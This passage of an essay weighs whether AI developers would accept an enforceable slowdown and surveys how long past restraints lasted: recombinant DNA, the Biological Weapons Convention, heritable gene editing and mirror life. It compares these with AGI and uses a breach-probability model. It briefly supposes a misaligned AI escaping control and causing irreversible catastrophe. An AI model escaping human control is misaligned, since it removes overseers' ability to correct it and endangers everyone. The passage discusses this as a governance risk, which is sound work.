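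Other commitments depended on what competitors did. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). In July, AI company employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

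Anthropic committed on its own to letting the evaluators in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators could help each company understand what the others were doing, but letting them in does not oblige anyone to slow down. The slowdown Amodei wanted still depended on other companies and governments.

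Governments have not required it so far. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a series of talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Axios described this as an agreement to talk in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks could lead to a treaty, but as of early October neither government had accepted a limit on the AI it could build.

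### Why they kept going

On one reading of this record, people who understand the danger build AI anyway. Amodei and Altman knew far more about advanced AI than the students in Bonn knew about the climate, and both called for a slower pace while their companies kept releasing more capable models. They may want to win, or may think the world is safer if their own company leads. A dath ilani education would not obviously remove either motive, since a clever and public-spirited person might have more reason than most to believe they should be the one to build AGI.

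Or developers may be racing because nobody can promise them that the others will stop. Anthropic's new policy fits this explanation, because it makes pausing depend on how close the competition is. So does OpenAI's call on 9 September for mandatory national safety rules. In the payoff model, confidence that rivals will stop lets a cautious bloc hold back. A competent society could provide that confidence through inspections and penalties, as the agreement MIRI's researchers drafted is meant to do.

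The laboratory evidence gives this second explanation some support. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when fear of crossing an uncertain threshold is not enough to make countries cooperate, they have to enforce cooperation themselves. Hurlstone and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out made joining worthwhile even for a country that cared only about its own interests.

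But offers to slow down are weak evidence that anyone would. A chief executive who expects competitors to refuse gives up almost nothing by making such an offer, and may gain a reputation for caution. In the experiments, people paid less than they had pledged when they didn't know where the threshold was, and AI developers don't know where theirs is either. A signed promise to stop would be much better evidence if it carried a heavy penalty for breaking it and took effect only once every serious competitor had signed. None of the commitments made in September took that form.

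Anthropic's original pledge to pause shows why the penalty matters, because the company made the pledge alone and could withdraw it alone when circumstances changed. Patell and Guest describe two versions of this problem between countries. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer, and new leaders may not want to keep a promise their predecessors made. Inspections of what a country is doing now can't establish what its next government will want.

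Both explanations also assume that everyone involved sees the danger, and in 2026 not everyone did. Promises from competitors do little to restrain people who think the risk is small. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Trump said the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

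The record therefore best supports the second explanation for Anthropic and OpenAI, but only tentatively, because nobody has yet offered them an enforceable agreement. A competent society could offer one. Its members would also have more accurate beliefs about the danger, so fewer of them would dismiss it, but the society would still need the power to overrule those who did. Dath ilan's government can stop people from building AGI whether or not they agree that it is dangerous.

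## How long past restraints on technology have lasted

Governments and scientists have given up other tempting technologies, in a few cases for decades, and they had far more at stake than the students in Bonn. Their decisions are hard to learn from because people remember inventions that were built better than those that were not.

### Technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of technologies that many of their contemporaries thought inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Governments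 also dropped most of the 30 or more nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

Cases of restraint are easy to miss. Weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were, and some governments left no public record of what they decided against. Even where a record survives, later readers may assume that the idea would never have worked. AI has the same problem today. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders can see little of how developers decide whether to build a system at all.

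It is also easy to see restraint where there was none. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. He suggested that petrol cars overtook electric ones in America partly because buyers thought them more masculine. One reader, Gietelink Oldenziel, thought battery limitations were a likelier explanation, since batteries' energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it until 1733. A list of restraints can also make them look stronger than they were, since it leaves out breaches that stayed secret.

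The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, and then study the promising ones. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't show what share of such temptations people resist.

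AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated so far and 14 that it has not. The three are geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially), nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering alone might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but most of these benefits would have gone to the public. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the incentive for the people who held back may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. It predicts that companies will find it easier to keep the profits from AI than those from geoengineering or nuclear power.

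Geoengineering also shows how suddenly a restraint can weaken. Scientists proposed it in 1974, but research on it was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Opponents have still stopped even small outdoor experiments, so the restraint on using geoengineering has lasted longer than the restraint on studying it.

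The longest restraint that people usually cite is Tokugawa Japan's on firearms, which the shoguns licensed and restricted but never abolished. Maas's survey lists it as a ban lasting 250 years, and Dafoe used it as his main example. Noel Perrin popularized the story in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, but David Howell and other historians of Japan have since corrected it. Samurai armies kept their guns, gunsmiths went on working, and peasants owned large numbers of guns to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. Demand for new weapons fell mainly because Japan had hardly any wars for two centuries after 1638. Japan's guns did fall behind Europe's, so a unified country with no strong rival nearby can apparently let a military technology stagnate, though that is much less than persuading a whole society to give one up.

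### Seven months without recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that genes from a tumour virus could get into *E. coli* and spread, and he persuaded his colleague Paul Berg to hold off on part of his own research.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The 11 signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile research.

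Some biologists had objected to caution even before the 1974 letter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a 1973 meeting at which Francis Black of Yale argued that anyone who believed in trying to control cancer ought to accept some risk. Many scientists protested against the letter too, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

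Scientists had to observe the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments for only seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, issued guidelines in 1976. The riskiest experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. Others required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. No law enforced the guidelines, but the NIH could withhold money, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies complied voluntarily.

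Researchers did not always follow the rules. In 1977, a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and started again. The breach did no known harm. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines. The pause ended quickly, although Matthew Barnett expected temporary pauses to grow longer. The research that followed led to synthetic insulin and new vaccines.

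Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause until scientists either understood the hazards better or could keep the new molecules from spreading. The second condition was much easier to meet. Once biologists could work with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, they could study the hazards in experiments where a mistake would probably be harmless. People waiting to build AGI can experiment this safely with weak systems, but if Yudkowsky is right, they can't do so with the first system capable of killing everyone.

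### A treaty and a secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and 188 states have joined. Many governments found these weapons repugnant and doubted that they would be much use in war. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. Most countries therefore gave up little by signing, which may be why they accepted a treaty with no system of verification.

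The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet leaders may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

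The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning and got away with it for well over a decade. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since 1975, and they credit the convention with keeping people safe. It may have helped, but governments also had other reasons not to use the weapons, including fear of retaliation. A ban that prevented the use of AGI but not its development could fail before anyone decided to use it.

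Biopreparat is also a real example of a secret on something like dath ilan's scale. If 30,000 people worked there and one exposed it after 15 years, the rate was about one exposure per 450,000 person-years. Most of the staff probably knew only a small part of the programme, and the penalties for talking were severe. At the same rate, a project with 2 million insiders would be exposed about four times a year. Dath ilan's Keepers would have to be far better at keeping secrets than the Soviet state.

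### The first edited babies

In 2012, scientists adapted CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. A genetic change made to a human embryo can pass to all of that person's descendants, and some biologists soon called for a ban on using CRISPR to make such changes. *Trust in Science* compares their campaign to the one over recombinant DNA, because both began with informal discussions among colleagues, followed by a published appeal and then a conference. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

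Less than three years later, He Jiankui edited human embryos to try to protect the children from HIV. He announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018, and a third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade the procedure. A court found that he had forged ethical approval documents and sentenced him to three years in prison and a large fine. Several scientists outside China had known something about his plans, but none of them stopped him or told the public.

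Outsiders could not have recognised a gene-edited child by looking. He Jiankui was caught because, like any scientist hoping for fame, he wanted people to know what he had done. Someone who cared only about the result might have kept quiet, so there could already be a second, unrecorded case.

The ban on creating gene-edited babies survived He Jiankui's violation of it, and may have become stronger. Most scientists condemned him, China tightened its laws, and others saw him go to prison. By 2025, no other group had publicly reported creating edited babies, although American start-ups had begun raising money to study how to do so safely. Researchers could go back to obeying the ban, and the rest of the world could try again to enforce it, because the consequences, though serious for the families, were limited to three children and any children they have.

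### A warning about mirror life

Amino acids and sugars can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural life uses right-handed sugars and almost exclusively left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics depend on the shapes of natural molecules, so they might not work against it. The bacterium could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

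In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in *Science* that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The restraint they proposed would therefore last until such evidence emerges, which may never happen. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until they analysed the danger. This is some of the best evidence that informed people will choose restraint, because these scientists gave up something they had wanted to do.

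Forgoing mirror bacteria meant giving up little that others wanted. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, and adds that chemists could probably make enough of the useful mirror molecules without the bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. AGI would also give whoever had it a strategic advantage, and would probably offer far larger civilian benefits.

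By October 2026, the restraint on mirror life had held for 22 months without a serious test. The WHO expects that creating mirror life will remain impossible for at least a decade. BBC Science Focus reported in July that no research group was known to be working on it, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) report in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may continue because they reject the warnings or think they could control the risk.

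Official action has lagged behind the scientists' warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but that the main British research funder only added mirror organisms to its guidance on research that people could misuse. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created, and that the British government committed to working on the risks. The Carnegie Endowment has convened a working group to recommend where governments should set limits.

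One difficulty is deciding where to set those limits. Some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make its proteins, while others are still debating which earlier steps to avoid. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that continued progress on the components could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, so more people could attempt it. A response in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* points out that rules legitimate researchers agree among themselves would not stop someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

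Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to succeed before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment might be impossible afterwards. They reject secrecy as infeasible and destabilising, since the materials and skills are already available around the world, and they want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Dath ilan's leaders hid their danger before the necessary skills had spread, which a society can't do if it learns of a danger only after publishing most of the science.

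### How the cases compare with AGI

| Restraint | How long it has held | Benefit forgone | Visibility of a breach | Who could breach it | Would one breach be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months, then rules | A short delay to research | Fairly high, once scientists published | A small number of laboratories | Some feared so, but it wasn't |
| Biological weapons | 51 years in force, with a major breach from the start | Weapons of doubtful value | Low for more than a decade | Many states | Not usually |
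| Heritable genome editing | Under 3 years from the summit to the first known breach | Possible prevention of some diseases | Low unless someone talks | Many laboratories and clinics | For the family, but not for humanity |
| Mirror life | 22 months, untested | Apparently little | Perhaps low until it spread | Probably nobody yet | Possibly, for much of life on Earth |
| AGI | Not yet attempted | Possibly longer lives, great wealth and power | Higher for large data centres than for algorithms | A few large developers, then more as costs fall | Yes, if it is misaligned and escapes control |

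None of the restraints in the table required giving up a large benefit and also guarded against a breach that nobody could undo. The recombinant DNA moratorium worked best, but it was also the shortest, at seven months, and required the smallest sacrifice, and biologists expected to resume most of their research afterward. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons enough to violate the ban on them, but the world survived the violation. Biologists give up little by not creating mirror life.

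How easily people can spot a violation depends partly on the technology. AI Impacts observes that people soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power station, whereas a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. As algorithms improve, a violation could become as hard to detect as an edited gene.

### Surviving a breach

A restraint can last for decades because nobody breaks it or because the damage is limited when somebody does. The convention on biological weapons and the rule against gene-editing babies were both broken, and both survived because the damage was limited. If a single misaligned system is enough to kill everyone, a restraint on AGI could survive only if nobody broke it.

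Over long periods, a rule's chance of preventing disaster depends heavily on how often a breach causes one. Suppose someone seriously breaks a rule once every 25 years on average, and each breach has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The rule has a 98 percent chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster, and a 92 percent chance of getting through 200. If every breach causes a disaster, those chances fall to 14 percent and 0.03 percent, even though breaches are no more frequent. In the hazard-rate model, the yearly hazard rises from 0.04 percent to 4 percent. A historian would probably consider the first rule a great success after 50 years, but relying on a rule that is broken that often to prevent AGI would probably be fatal.

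AI Impacts makes a related point by comparing AI with nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. If one powerful AI could endanger the whole world, preventing most such AIs would not be enough.

Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that a restraint will last, unless the record were extremely long. If nobody has broken a rule in 50 years, the yearly chance of a breach could still be as high as 6 percent, since a rule with that chance would last 50 years without a breach about one time in 20. A society that wanted a 97 percent chance of holding back from AGI for 200 years would need a yearly chance of breach of at most about 1 in 6,600. Establishing that with the same 95 percent confidence would take nearly 20,000 years without a breach. If all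 of Maas's 160 candidates were comparable restraints, which they aren't, each would need a record of about 124 years without a breach.

Defenders of restraint can reply that breaches helped people strengthen the old rules. He Jiankui's experiment led to tougher laws, and AI Impacts suggests that disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident can shape public attitudes for decades. People might learn similar lessons from failed attempts to build AGI or from accidents with weaker systems, but inspectors would learn only from the attempts they discovered in time.

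### Beyond the historical record

Nobody can say how often these restraints would have failed in dath ilan, because none of them comes from a society like it. A world government would remove the rivalry that gave the Soviet Union a reason to cheat, but not the ambition of someone like He Jiankui. The colleagues who kept quiet about him were educated and understood the rule. Dath ilan might have caught him through surveillance, or taught his colleagues to report him. It would have more trouble catching another Biopreparat, because its own secret project already hides a vast number of scientists behind false careers, and the public would have no obvious way to tell a corrupt project from an honest one.

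No one has held back for centuries from a technology worth as much as AGI might be. Japan's long peace came closest in length, but the Japanese kept their guns. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for 51 years, but a member government secretly developed the weapons it bans for roughly the first 17.
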